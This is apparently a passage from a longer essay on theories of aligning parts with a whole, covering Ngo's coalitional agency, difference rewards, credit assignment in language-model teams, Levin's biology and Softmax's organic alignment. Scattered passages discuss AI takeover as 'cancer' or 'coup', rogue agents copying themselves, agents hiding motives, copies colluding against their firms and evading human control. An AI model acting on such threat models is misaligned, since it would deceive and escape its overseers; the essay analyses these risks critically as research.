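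Where it stops depends on how boldly the agents bet. If each maximises the expected logarithm of its money, a standard rule for gamblers who want their money to grow steadily, the price $\pi$ is the average of their beliefs $p_i$, weighted by their shares of the money $w_i$:

$$\pi = \sum_i w_i p_i.$$

Here the price is 70 cents. If Friday is hot, the forecaster ends up with about 64 dollars and the sales agent with 36. If it is cool, they end up with about 17 and 83 dollars. For bettors of this type, each bettor's share of the money changes by exactly the same rule as a player's weight in Critch's machine. Ngo reads Critch's theorem as evidence that agents who bargain over procedures will tend to arrive at some kind of prediction market.

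A market also pays agents to find contradictions. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if Friday is hot and another pays $1 if it is cool. If they sell for 70 and 40 cents, anyone who sells one of each collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. Sub-agents can also specialise, since a trader who knows only about the weather can ignore everything else.

However, traders have a reason to be honest only if they care about nothing but their winnings, and Ngo's sub-agents have goals of their own by definition. If the shop orders drinks whenever the ticket price is above 80 cents, the sales agent may buy tickets it thinks are overpriced, because getting the drinks could be worth more to it than the money it loses.

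### An auction for plans

Ngo doesn't think markets can choose actions. An agent that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but an agent that wants the plan to happen has to control every part, which here means the order, the shelf and the price tag. So he would let sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward that follows. He takes this idea from BRIA, a framework by Abram Demski and others.

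Suppose drinks would bring a reward of 60 and cubes a reward of 45. If the shop picked the plan with the highest claimed value, the cubes agent could claim 100. In an auction, it would have to outbid the drinks agent to get the shelf. If it paid 61 to win, it would collect 45 and lose 16. Ngo argues that rational sub-agents never bid more than the reward they expect.

However, they may well bid less, since the drinks agent would rather pay 46 than 60. Economists' standard fix is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. The drinks agent then pays 45 for any winning bid, so it can't gain by bidding below 60 and might lose the shelf if it does. But this works only for a single auction. As a commenter on Ngo's proposal points out, an agent might overbid today to mislead the others and benefit later.

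Honest bids don't guarantee that the best plan wins, either. If the drinks agent's reward is the revenue from drinks, and half of that revenue comes from customers who would otherwise have bought juice from the next shelf, the agent is willing to bid for a plan that does the shop little good. Someone has to define the reward so that it includes effects on the rest of the shop.

### A vote on values

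Defining the reward means deciding what the shop is for. A prediction market can't settle that, because no later event will show which answer was right, so Ngo turns to voting. He favours the *random ballot*, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for an imagined parliament of moral views. Every sub-agent votes for one option, and one ballot is drawn at random to decide the winner. If 40% of the votes are for profit, 35% for satisfied customers and 25% for low waste, those percentages are also the options' chances of winning.

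In a random ballot, a vote matters only if the lottery picks it, and then its option wins, so voters can't do better than to name their favourite. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, this is the only kind of voting rule that always makes honesty best and never picks an option if there is another that everyone prefers. Ngo also notes that its randomness avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ordinary way of combining rankings can meet a few basic demands of fairness.

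Ngo likes that voters have reason to make deals. Suppose the profit agent and the customer agent have half the votes each. Each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a loyalty discount at 0.7. If they vote for their favourites, each can expect 0.5 on average, but if both vote for the discount, each gets 0.7 for certain. He thinks that many rounds of such deals would produce coalitions within coalitions.

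But honesty is best only when there are no deals. If the profit agent switches to the discount and the customer agent breaks its promise, the customer agent can expect 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. The profit agent can gain in the same way. Each agent does best by breaking the deal, whatever the other does.

Bargaining also rewards extreme opening positions, as Ngo acknowledges. Suppose the customer agent first threatens to vote for giving all the stock away, which the profit agent values at −1. Without a deal, the profit agent can now expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so it will accept any compromise worth more than 0 to it. Before the threat, it would have rejected anything worth less than 0.5.

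It is also hard to decide what to do with the result. If the shop runs a new lottery for each decision, it will behave erratically. In simulations by Jørgensen and colleagues, the countries that chose a random citizen to decide looked least like agents. Ngo instead treats the vote shares as a probability distribution and would judge plans by how far their outcomes diverge from it.

That makes the shop steadier, but it can remove the reason to vote honestly. If every plan leads to one certain result, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a plan from the vote is the negative logarithm of that result's vote share. This is 0.92 for profit, 1.05 for pleased customers and 1.39 for little waste. The plan whose result has the most votes wins, as in an ordinary plurality election. If the agent that cares about waste prefers pleased customers to profit, it now has a reason to vote for pleased customers.

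### Do the two routes meet?

Ngo's *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that these two routes converge. He conjectures that, in many cases, utility maximisers that bargained ideally over procedures would end up with something like his modified version of active inference. The group's beliefs would then be the prices in its market, and its goals would be the result of its vote.

Critch's theorem supports the part about markets but doesn't apply to auctions or votes. Even for markets, the match is incomplete, because a market price is supposed to be a single view for the whole group, and Critch's machine has no such view. Ngo calls all of this "vague and tentative", and says the theory needs much more mathematical structure before it can count as a theory of agency. He would like it to predict which coalitions sub-agents would form and under what conditions.

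One commenter objects that requiring incentive compatibility rules out almost nothing. By a standard result called the revelation principle, any procedure with strategic participants has a truthful equivalent, in which the participants tell their real preferences to a go-between who plays their best strategies for them. They have no reason to lie, because the go-between would then play worse on their behalf. For example, each of the shop's agents could admit its real preference to a go-between who then exaggerates for it, which would make the procedure truthful but no better than before.

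I-cut-you-choose needs no go-between, and Ngo could reply that he is interested in procedures that agents can run without trusting anyone. But a procedure can give nobody a reason to lie and still be bad, as when a shop ignores all reports and always stocks cubes.

Rules that encourage honesty can also prevent good trades. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item, where either might value it more. They proved that no procedure can make the two trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, if both must be free to refuse, each must do best by being honest when the other is honest, and no outsider adds money. A coalition of agents that can't see one another's goals should therefore expect to miss some good deals. Ngo accepts this sort of loss, just as democracies tolerate inefficient competition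 between parties.

### Holding a coalition together

Ngo had already worried about broken promises in *Coalitional agency*, where he first set out the idea. He treats an agent's goals as sub-agents that know their situation and bargain over how the agent will change. Keeping a promise made by an earlier, more ignorant version of the agent may require a large sacrifice, and no outsider enforces the promise. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones. Since agents gain a lot from being able to trust themselves, many might settle on keeping their promises. One of his main aims is to find out whether they would.

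The text also discusses what the economist Robin Hanson calls organisational rot, in which an organisation becomes less effective as the boundaries between its departments break down. A coalition in which everyone has a say in every decision seems prone to this. Clear limits on what each sub-agent decides would help, as would reorganising occasionally, but members may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

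A coalition might also give all power to one member. A critic of Ngo argues that sub-agents could pick a leader at random, and the group would then be an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replies that this is far from the best deal available. Suppose two members are dividing a cake. If each extra slice is worth less to them than the last, they prefer an equal split to a coin toss for the whole cake, and Ngo is right. If every slice is worth the same, the toss is as good for each of them on average as the split, and Ngo's reply fails.

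He grants that coalitions are unstable, just as countries can fall into dictatorship, but adds that dictatorships tend to lose out to countries that avoided it. Another participant in the discussion expects this to last only until AI can do most work, because a dictator will then no longer need a willing population. The historical pattern is also weak evidence about sub-agents inside a machine.

### Would one ideal agent do?

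The same critic thinks the theory of a single agent is good enough. His standard is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but a rough approximation learned to play several simple games from scratch. Like a basic chess engine, AIXI keeps its beliefs separate from its goals and contains no sub-agents. So agents don't have to be coalitions, and the critic suspects that any sub-agents in a highly optimised system would end up as mere components.

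Ngo concedes that a sub-agent at the bottom of the hierarchy, which only has to pick up a cup within the next second, can be a simple utility maximiser. He also concedes that a perfect planner doesn't need a coalition. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it has calculated so far ahead. But he thinks an agent that has to invent new concepts as it goes can't ignore them. It should leave room for a sub-agent that has learned that a certain kind of clever plan fails, even if that sub-agent can't fault the plan in the plan's own terms. The critic has since become less sure that the standard theory of belief is complete, but remains unconvinced that coalitions are the remedy.

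Another commenter argues that a single agent could get the benefits of a coalition just by choosing to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo replies that a company could equally be described as a set of contracts between individuals, but that this description leaves out things like a political fight over the company's personnel policy. His reply seems right to me as a point about description.

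For safety, people may prefer an agent whose goals don't change. One commenter complains that a framework built on conflict between imperfect agents makes it very hard to show that the whole will keep its goals, though he grants that no existing theory of limited agents does better. Ngo sees a possible benefit in the conflict. Even if an AI could evade human control, a sub-agent that sided with people might gain influence over the others because it could warn people about them. This would work only if people could hear the warning and act on it.

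### Ngo's work since 2025

Ngo published the three mechanisms in March 2025. He planned first to find the mathematics, then to search neural networks for sub-agents that interact as the theory predicts, map their motives, and finally monitor them for signs of lying. One test of the mathematics was whether it could explain the Waluigi effect.

The paper by Lee and colleagues, which he co-wrote, appeared that September and takes up this test. It replaces the market, the auction and the vote with a pool whose members can't lie, because their probability distributions are given. The theory becomes more exact because it leaves out the strategic behaviour that Ngo had found missing from active inference.

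His more recent writing is less formal. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* defines autonomy as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile, and argues that people who think in economic terms overlook how efficiency erodes it. Similarly, coalition members that merge in the most efficient way may lose the ability to leave. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he still holds that the principles of agency are scale-free, and infers that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help with technical alignment. MATS, a training programme where he supervises researchers, lists among his interests how large agents change the values of their sub-agents. His three mechanisms don't cover this because they take the sub-agents' values as given.

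### Rewards from a designer

Wolpert and Tumer's collective intelligence programme assumes a designer who knows what the group should achieve and can decide what to reward each agent for, whereas Ngo's sub-agents have no one in charge. The designer writes the group's goal as a function $G$ of everything the agents do, and gives each agent $i$ a private reward that it will learn to maximise.

A good private reward has two properties. An agent can never raise its own reward by lowering the group's result, $G$, and it can tell how its actions affect its reward without too much interference from other agents' actions. Paying each agent its own earnings often lets it gain by lowering $G$. Paying every agent $G$ prevents this but tends to make it hard for an agent to see the effect of its own actions. Suppose 100 agents each add an independent amount to $G$, and each amount varies by about 1 point.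 The other 99 agents together make $G$ vary by about 10 points, so an agent would need about 100 attempts to detect that a change in its own behaviour was worth 1 point.

The *difference reward* does better on both counts. It is the group's result minus the result the group would have had without the agent:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $z$ is what all the agents do and $z_{-i}$ is the same with agent $i$ taken out. Wolpert and Tumer called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Agent $i$ can't affect the second term. Any change in its behaviour therefore changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes $G$. The subtraction also removes much of what the other agents contribute, and in the example with 100 agents it removes all of it.

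Suppose $n$ agents use a shared resource, such as a fast connection, and each gets $6 - n$ from it. The total is $n(6-n)$. The difference reward of the last agent to join is

$$n(6-n) - (n-1)(7-n) = 7 - 2n.$$

| Users | Each user gets | Total | Difference reward of the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

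Agents that keep what they get will join as long as they get anything, so five join and the total is 5. With difference rewards, each agent's reward also counts the losses it causes the others. A fourth agent would get 2 points for itself but take 1 point from each of the other three, so its reward would be −1. It therefore stays out, and the total for the three users is 9. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which worked well in the simulated countries, charges voters on the same principle.

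The three users' difference rewards add up to 3, although the total is 9. This doesn't matter for software, since a reward is just a number in training, but a firm that paid its staff this way would have to decide who gets the other 6.

Difference rewards don't always lead to the best result either. Suppose one agent can order a fridge for 10 and another can order drinks for 5, and the fridge and drinks together would bring in 40. If neither has acted, each would lose by acting alone, so both may stay idle and the shop misses a profit of 25. The method ensures only that when no agent can raise its own reward by itself, none can raise the group's result by itself.

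### Bars, routers and aeroplanes

Wolpert and Tumer tested their rewards on a version of a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people decide when to go to a bar that is no fun when crowded. Each agent picks one night of the week. If $x$ agents pick the same night, that night adds $x e^{-x/c}$ to the group's result, where $c$ is the ideal attendance.

With 168 agents and an ideal attendance of 6 a night, the bar is far too small for everyone. Agents that care only about their own evening spread out evenly, 24 to a night, and the total is about 3.1. The best total, about 13.2, comes when six agents go on each of six nights and the other 132 go on the seventh. Difference rewards can keep those 132 on the crowded night, because an agent that moved to a good night would make that night slightly worse for the others.

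In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer report that rewards of this kind had produced results up to orders of magnitude better than giving every agent the group's result. In the bar example, however, the 132 agents on the bad night get practically nothing and would have been better off in the selfish arrangement. This doesn't matter if the agents are routers, but people, or agents acting for people, would have good reason to leave.

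*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002) applied the method to routers. When each router sends traffic along the path that is quickest for that traffic, adding a new link to a network can slow everything down, because too many routers use it. In simulations, routers with rewards designed by this method almost always avoided the slowdown. They also did better overall than routers that followed the shortest path, even though they had less information.

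Tumer and Adrian Agogino later tried difference rewards on air traffic, using a simulator developed at NASA. In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (2007), each agent controls one point in the sky and sets how far apart planes must be when they pass it. Agents with individual rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that all received the group's result, and by up to 67% compared with a method the industry used at the time. These are the best cases, and the planes were simulated, but the task was much more realistic than the bar problem.

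### Credit in teams of language models

Computing a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent. This is easy when $G$ is a formula. For the lunchroom shop, it would mean running the business for another few months without Seymour Cash, and customers might behave differently the second time. Comparing the shop before and after Cash arrived is easier, but the difference would also reflect everything else that changed.

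Reinforcement learning researchers often estimate the missing term instead. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) did this with agents that controlled units in the video game StarCraft. A central critic was trained to predict the team's reward. It compared the predicted reward for an agent's action with the average prediction across the actions that agent might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

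Some researchers working with language models avoid the question by rewarding the team as a whole. Liu, Amato and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models together on writing and coding tasks with a joint reward. This may work for two or three agents, since each faces little interference from the others, but it should get harder as teams grow.

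Others try to work out afterwards which agent was responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 teams of language models and had people mark which agent caused each failure and at which step. They then asked language models to do the same from the logs. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Current models would probably do better than the older ones they tested, but a reward that goes to the wrong agent nearly half the time would be a poor basis for training.

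Even a perfect log wouldn't determine how to share the credit. Suppose two agents independently find the same bug, and fixing it is worth 10. If either agent had been absent, the other would still have found the bug, so both difference rewards are 0. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages what an agent adds over every order in which the team could have assembled, and gives each agent 5. But calculating it requires the result for every possible sub-team, and a team of ten has 1,024, including the empty one. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested language models reason about their contributions in roughly this way, then negotiate how to divide the reward. This brings back Ngo's problem, because an agent that negotiates its share has a reason to overstate what it did.

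### Someone has to write down the goal

All of these methods assume that the designer can write down $G$. Credit assignment then passes $G$ on to the parts, including any mistakes in it. If $G$ is the shop's monthly profit, an agent that finds a way to overcharge customers gets a reward equal to the extra profit, and gets it more reliably than under a cruder scheme. The methods align the parts with $G$ but don't ensure that $G$ matches what people want.

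Ngo's procedures don't need such a formula, because the members set the group's goal by bargaining. But that goal reflects what the members want, and people outside the coalition have no vote on it.

A designer can add whatever is missing to $G$, such as a penalty for breaking the law, but must first notice what is missing. With profit as $G$, Claudius would have earned a reward for the onion contract if the deal looked profitable, and Cash would have earned one for approving it. To prevent this, the designer would have had to write a formula that covered the Onion Futures Act.

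## What do cells and organisms show about aligning parts with a whole?

A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and nearly all of them work for the body as a whole. A liver cell, for example, does chemical work for the body even though no designer sets its goal or rewards it. The cell has no model of the animal it belongs to and no role in deciding what the animal does. Some researchers conclude that evolution has already found a way to align parts with a whole, and that AI developers could copy it.

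### Larger goals and smaller ones

Michael Levin thinks that every level of an organism, from networks of molecules up to cells, tissues and organs, solves its own problems. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) uses "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles. A thermostat has a goal in this sense. A single cell might have the goal of keeping its chemistry stable, while a group of cells can have the goal of building a complete leg. When an animal that can regrow limbs loses one, its cells rebuild the limb and then stop, although no single cell represents the shape of the whole limb.

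Zhang and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers scrambled the positions of tadpoles' facial features. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, the features moved to the correct places anyway. The tissue must therefore respond in some way to how far the face is from normal, because if each feature moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frog's face would be scrambled too. In another experiment, a tail grafted onto an animal's flank turned into a limb, which is what belongs there.

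Levin explains such feats by communication. A lone cell can sense and affect only its immediate surroundings, but cells that exchange signals form a network that covers a larger area, so together they can pursue larger goals. Cancer reverses this process. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) summarises Levin's view that a cell that loses contact with the network also loses the collective's goal, goes back to pursuing its own, and becomes less specialised, more like a cell in an embryo. On this account, a cancer cell no longer treats the body as part of itself, but it needn't be greedier than a liver cell.

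The more common account of cancer starts with mutations that damage a cell's controls on growth. Cells with such mutations outgrow their neighbours and spread by natural selection inside the body. The two accounts are compatible, since a mutation can also damage communication between cells, but they suggest different remedies for a team of AI agents. Better communication should help if agents go astray because they lose contact with the group, but if they go astray because they benefit from it, the team needs somebody to catch them.

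### Numbers that sort themselves

Real cells are so complicated that some undiscovered mechanism could always explain what they do. Zhang and colleagues therefore studied something much simpler, the standard computer programs for putting a list of numbers in order. Normally one central program moves all the numbers. In the study, each of 100 numbers followed its own copy of a rule:

- **Bubble.** A number looks at its neighbours. It swaps with the left one if that is larger, or with the right one if that is smaller.
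- **Insertion.** A number looks at everything to its left. If those numbers are in order, it swaps with its left neighbour whenever that neighbour is larger.
- **Selection.** A number aims for a particular place, at first the leftmost, and swaps with the number there if that number is larger.

All three versions sorted the list. Counting both comparisons and swaps, bubble sort took about two-thirds as many steps as its central program, and insertion sort took about half as many. Selection sort took slightly more steps in total than its central program and about eleven times as many swaps.

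Zhang and colleagues then "froze" some numbers, so that they didn't move when their rule called for it. The self-sorting lists ended up with fewer errors than the centrally sorted ones. The best rule depended on whether other numbers could move the frozen ones. With three frozen numbers that couldn't be moved, the bubble rule left 5.4 errors on average and the selection rule left 2.9. When other numbers could move the frozen ones, the bubble rule left 2.6 errors and the selection rule left 13.2.

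The lists also sometimes became less sorted before becoming more sorted, and under the bubble and insertion rules this happened more when more numbers were frozen. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification, a simple ability to move away from a goal to get around an obstacle, and nobody had programmed it.

This interpretation depends heavily on how one measures sortedness. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, the bubble rule swaps 4 and 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3. The study counts how many numbers are smaller than their left neighbour, and that rises from one to two, so the list seems to have moved backwards. But if one counts every pair in the wrong order, neighbours or not, the total falls from three to two. Every swap under the bubble and insertion rules lowers that total by exactly one, so by this measure the list never moves backwards, with or without frozen numbers.

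When Zhang and colleagues mixed numbers that followed different sorting rules in one list, the list still got sorted. Numbers with the same rule also clustered together for a while, even though none could detect another's rule. At the start, about half the numbers stood next to one with the same rule. In the mix of bubble and selection, this share peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both groups followed the same rule. Differences in speed may explain the clustering, without any preference for numbers with the same rule. Numbers that follow the selection rule sort faster, so they may reach their places first and end up side by side. The researchers tested this by allowing duplicate numbers, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list. Clusters lasted to the end only in the mixes that included selection, which supports the speed explanation.

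In the study's last test, which matters most for alignment, half the numbers sorted upwards and half downwards. The lists started out about 50% sorted and got stuck at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on which two sorting methods were paired. So parts with different methods can work together if they have the same goal, but parts with opposite goals get stuck at a result that none of them was aiming for. As in the active inference models, the researchers built in the shared goal from the start.

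### Acting together

*An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, by Tissot, Levin and colleagues, models how a group of simple agents becomes a unit. Each agent can only choose between two actions to reduce its own stress. The researchers add positive feedback on timing, which synchronizes the agents. Whole groups then suddenly begin to respond to the stresses on them as a single agent does, and they get better at solving problems.

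Similarly, people can move a stuck car only by pushing at the same time. The model also meets Kulveit's same-type requirement, because the group is the same minimal kind of agent as its members.

"Alignment" here means that the parts' internal rhythms match, not that the group pursues what any particular party wants. Synchrony lets a group act as one, which can be good or bad. For example, a brain has an epileptic seizure when too many of its neurons fire in step.

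### Should designers give the parts more freedom?

Michael Timothy Bennett argues that organisms adapt well because every level of them adapts. A cell taken out of a body keeps pursuing its own goals while it is alive, whereas a graphics processor taken out of a computer does nothing. In a typical AI system, only the top of the stack learns, mostly the model's parameters, while the chip and its instruction set stay fixed. Bennett compares this to a bureaucracy that can change only from the top down.

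He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt using little data and energy. He mentions a lab-grown collective of cells that learned to play the video game *Pong* with less experience than conventional learning programs needed, but adds that people had carefully tuned the conditions it learned in.

The core of his argument is a theorem he calls the Law of the Stack. A layer's policy rules some behaviours out and leaves others open. Those that remain open are the building blocks for the layer above, and from $m$ building blocks one can make at most $2^m$ combinations. So

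$$\epsilon + |O| \le 2^{m},$$

where $|O|$ is the number of outputs that count as correct in the upper layer, and $\epsilon$ is how many further possibilities its least restrictive correct policy leaves open. Bennett uses $\epsilon$ as a measure of how well the upper layer can adapt to new situations. If the lower layer leaves 3 behaviours open, the left side can be at most 8. If it leaves 10 open, the limit is 1,024.

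The theorem proves less than the argument needs. The limit grows so fast that it hardly restricts a real computer. A chip that left 300 behaviours open would allow the layer above it more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also concerns how much the lower layer permits rather than whether it changes, and a fixed layer can still permit a great deal. Bennett offers drone swarms, armies and markets as aids to intuition rather than evidence. He suggests testing the idea with simulated collectives in which researchers can vary how much control the parts have.

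Bennett's account of cancer is more useful to a designer. Every part of a group has a set of policies it can accept, and the group can have a common policy only if these sets overlap. Suppose a shop's sales agent can meet its targets by advertising or by giving discounts, and its finance agent can meet its own by advertising or by cutting stock. Advertising suits both, but if a manager bans it, they have no policy in common, and one agent has to break away for the other to carry on. Bennett calls such a group over-constrained. He concludes that designers should remove every constraint that isn't strictly necessary, and warns that regulation could cause the rogue behaviour it is meant to prevent.

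Over-constraint probably causes some failures in firms and could cause some in AI teams. But removing rules can also allow agents to agree on harmful policies. If the shop's agents may deceive customers, deception becomes one more policy that suits them both. Similarly, mutations that cause cancer often disable a constraint. A processor can't go rogue in Bennett's sense, because it has no goals of its own to go back to. A designer who gives the parts goals so that they can adapt also gives them a reason to stop serving the whole.

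### Softmax's programme

Softmax, a San Francisco start-up, wants to turn the biological analogy into a method. According to the outlet Core Memory, Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded it with a staff of about ten. The company lists Levin among its collaborators. *Align to flourish*, Softmax's mission statement, says organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal. Muscle cells and liver cells do different things from day to day, but both ultimately serve the organism.

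The plan has a cycle that Softmax hopes to repeat many times:

1. AI agents learn by trial and error in simple game-like worlds, where each has to find its role from what the others do.
2. Small groups learn to align, and researchers check whether their theory can measure it.
3. Each aligned group becomes a larger and more capable agent.
4. The behaviour of these larger agents becomes the training ground for the next round.

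Eventually the agents should be capable enough to align with people in the same way. Softmax also holds that an organism's goals aren't a simple sum of its cells' goals, so it expects something different from Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Softmax contrasts this with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong. The smarter the AI is compared with whoever controls it, the more often this will happen, so control works best when the AI is weak and people least need it. Organic alignment should improve as agents get smarter, because they get better at learning how to fit in.

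The worry about control is reasonable, and many people who work on controlling AI share it. The claim about organic alignment is harder to believe, because a smarter agent is better at seeing both what the group needs and when it could cheat unnoticed. Whether it helps the group or cheats depends on what it wants, which the training was supposed to determine.

The biological evidence also supports Softmax's position less clearly than Softmax suggests. Bodies use top-down control too, for example through nerves and hormones, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that biology has important examples of it. One critic of Softmax adds that evolution is weak evidence about what engineers should do, because it can't plan and so couldn't have designed an organism from the top down even if that would have worked better.

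### Cancers and coups

In an exchange with the same critic, Shear conceded that organic alignment has its own failures. He said they stereotypically look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. A coup needs to succeed only once, at the top, but cancer can start in any part at any time, so every agent has to keep itself aligned for as long as it exists. Shear thinks cells manage this because they are good at staying aligned and because an immune system steps in when they fail. He would regard an AI that tries to take over everything as already cancerous.

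Small risks add up quickly in a large group. If each of a million agents independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong on a given day, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A body can tolerate such odds because a tumour usually takes years to grow from a single cell, which leaves time to find and kill it. A rogue AI agent might copy itself in minutes, or persuade others to join it.

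The critic replied that Shear's plan therefore depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. This seems right, and it makes the two approaches more similar. An immune system for AI agents would have to decide which agents to stop, so someone would have to control or trust it.

### What Softmax has shown so far

No published result appears to show groups of agents aligning, becoming larger agents and then aligning with one another. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists essays from 2025 and 2026 but no paper that reports an experiment. Softmax's *Media* lists a July 2025 talk that gives a technical overview of how the company uses learning agents to evolve cooperation. A researcher Softmax has funded writes that the company's simulated agents tend to find stable roles, but gives no figures.

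The company has built games in which such results might appear. Softmax's *CoGames* supplied the software for a planned series of tests of how well AI agents align and cooperate with others. It began with one game, Cogs vs Clips, in which a team gets a collective score. By May 2026 Softmax had replaced this package with Coworld, a platform where people enter their coding agents in leagues of multiplayer games. One league plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints.

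Hanabi is a good test of whether agents can understand one another. But the rules give all players the same goal, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that agents with different goals can come to share one.

In the Softmax essay *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) acknowledges that much of this is still an aim. The essay discusses an online poll in which everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Agarwal notes that language models often choose blue when they answer quickly and red when they reason at length, though small changes in wording can change the answer.

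Pressing red is the safe choice for an individual. But if 49 people out of 100 press blue, those 49 die, and if 51 do, nobody dies. The best choice for someone who wants to save everyone therefore depends on what the others are like. Agarwal wants to train AI agents in environments with real bargaining, reputations and broken trust, so that they learn to keep cooperation going. He also admits that multicellular life has a history of cancers and evolutionary arms races, and that AI agents might learn to hide their motives faster in such a race.

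### Why cells cooperate

Evolutionary biologists have a fairly good explanation of why the cells of a body cooperate, and it relies less on communication than Levin's does. It has four main parts.

The first is relatedness. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping others tends to spread if

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is what helping costs the helper in offspring, $b$ is what the recipient gains, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. Cells in one body are nearly identical genetically, so $r$ is close to 1, and a skin cell's genes benefit from its death whenever the body gains more than the cell loses. For full siblings $r$ is a half, so the gain must be more than twice the cost. For strangers it is 0, and the gene doesn't spread this way at all.

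The second is that most animals begin life as a single cell. All of an animal's cells therefore start out with the same genes, and a mutation that makes one of them selfish usually dies with the body. The bodies of social amoebae don't begin this way. When food runs out, thousands of separate amoebae gather into one body. About a fifth die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top. Since the amoebae may come from different families, some families contribute less than their share to the stalk.

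The third is policing. Immune systems kill some abnormal cells, and honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay.

The fourth is shared reproduction. In most animals only eggs and sperm produce the next generation, so a liver cell's genes are passed on only if the body reproduces. A facial cancer of Tasmanian devils is a rare exception. It spreads between animals through bites, so it can outlive the body it came from, and it has killed a large part of the species.

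### Copies, mixed teams and people

These conditions apply very unevenly to AI.

| Condition | Copies of one model | Mixed AI systems | AIs with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatedness | Yes, in their parameters | No | No |
| Single-cell stage | Yes, unless copies keep learning separately | No | No |
| Policing | Possible, but copies share blind spots | Possible | Possible while people can follow what the AIs do |
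| Shared reproduction | Yes, if the developer keeps or retires them together | Only if someone ties their fates together | Partly, since people choose which models to copy |

Among groups of AI agents, copies of one model most resemble the cells of a body, because they all start from the same parameters and what a copy learns during a job is often lost when the job ends. But identical parameters don't guarantee cooperation, just as agents with identical preferences can conflict when each wants the same apple for itself. Cells with identical genes cooperate only because, for hundreds of millions of years, bodies with helpful cells left more offspring. If developers train a model only on tasks it does alone, that training doesn't select for helping its copies.

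If training did select for this, the group that survives or disappears together would be all the copies of the model, wherever they work. The analogy would then predict that a copy buying supplies for one firm and a copy selling them for another would help each other, perhaps at both firms' expense.

The mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy, is a better precedent for mixed systems. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that weren't closely related to their hosts. They cooperate largely because they reach the next generation inside the host's egg cells, and over time most of their genes have moved into the host's nucleus or disappeared. Unrelated partners can become one organism if neither can reproduce without the other. Models from competing companies are far less dependent on each other, because each can leave one team and join another the next day.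 A designer could make them more dependent by keeping or replacing whole teams instead of single models.

People and AI systems aren't related and don't reproduce together, but people do choose which models to copy. In that respect, their relationship is closer to domestication than to multicellular life. Dogs are friendly to people largely because people kept and bred the friendly ones. This precedent is quite encouraging, but in Softmax's terms it is control from above. Such selection also works only while people still make the choice and can tell a friendly AI from one that just acts friendly.

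### How far cooperation extends

A critic of scale-free theories argues that cooperation extends about as far as selection acts on the group. Ants in one colony live or die together, so they mostly cooperate. The same reasoning applies to time. If no rival could bankrupt a firm within ten years, the firm can make ten-year investments.

This is a problem for Softmax's repeated cycle. Suppose a million agents form 10,000 groups of 100, these form 100 larger groups, and those form one whole. A selection process can compare 10,000 small groups and keep the best, but it has only 100 groups to compare at the next level and one at the top. If that whole is supposed to include all people and all AI systems, there is only ever one, so nobody can breed from the successful versions and discard the rest.

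Softmax could reply that its agents learn during their lives and needn't wait for selection. Humans offer some support for this. The same critic points out that millions of people cooperate in a country that can send someone to the moon, which we wouldn't predict from the scale of selection alone. He thinks this is because agents above a certain level of intelligence extend their values well beyond the groups that shaped them.

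Organic alignment on the largest scale seems to require AI agents to extend cooperation beyond the group in which they learned it. Studying cells can't show whether agents will do this, because a liver cell doesn't start cooperating with other people's livers. A more informative test would be to train agents to cooperate in groups of four, then put them among a hundred unfamiliar agents with different goals and see whether they still cooperate.

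## Can a system be trusted because its parts can be checked?

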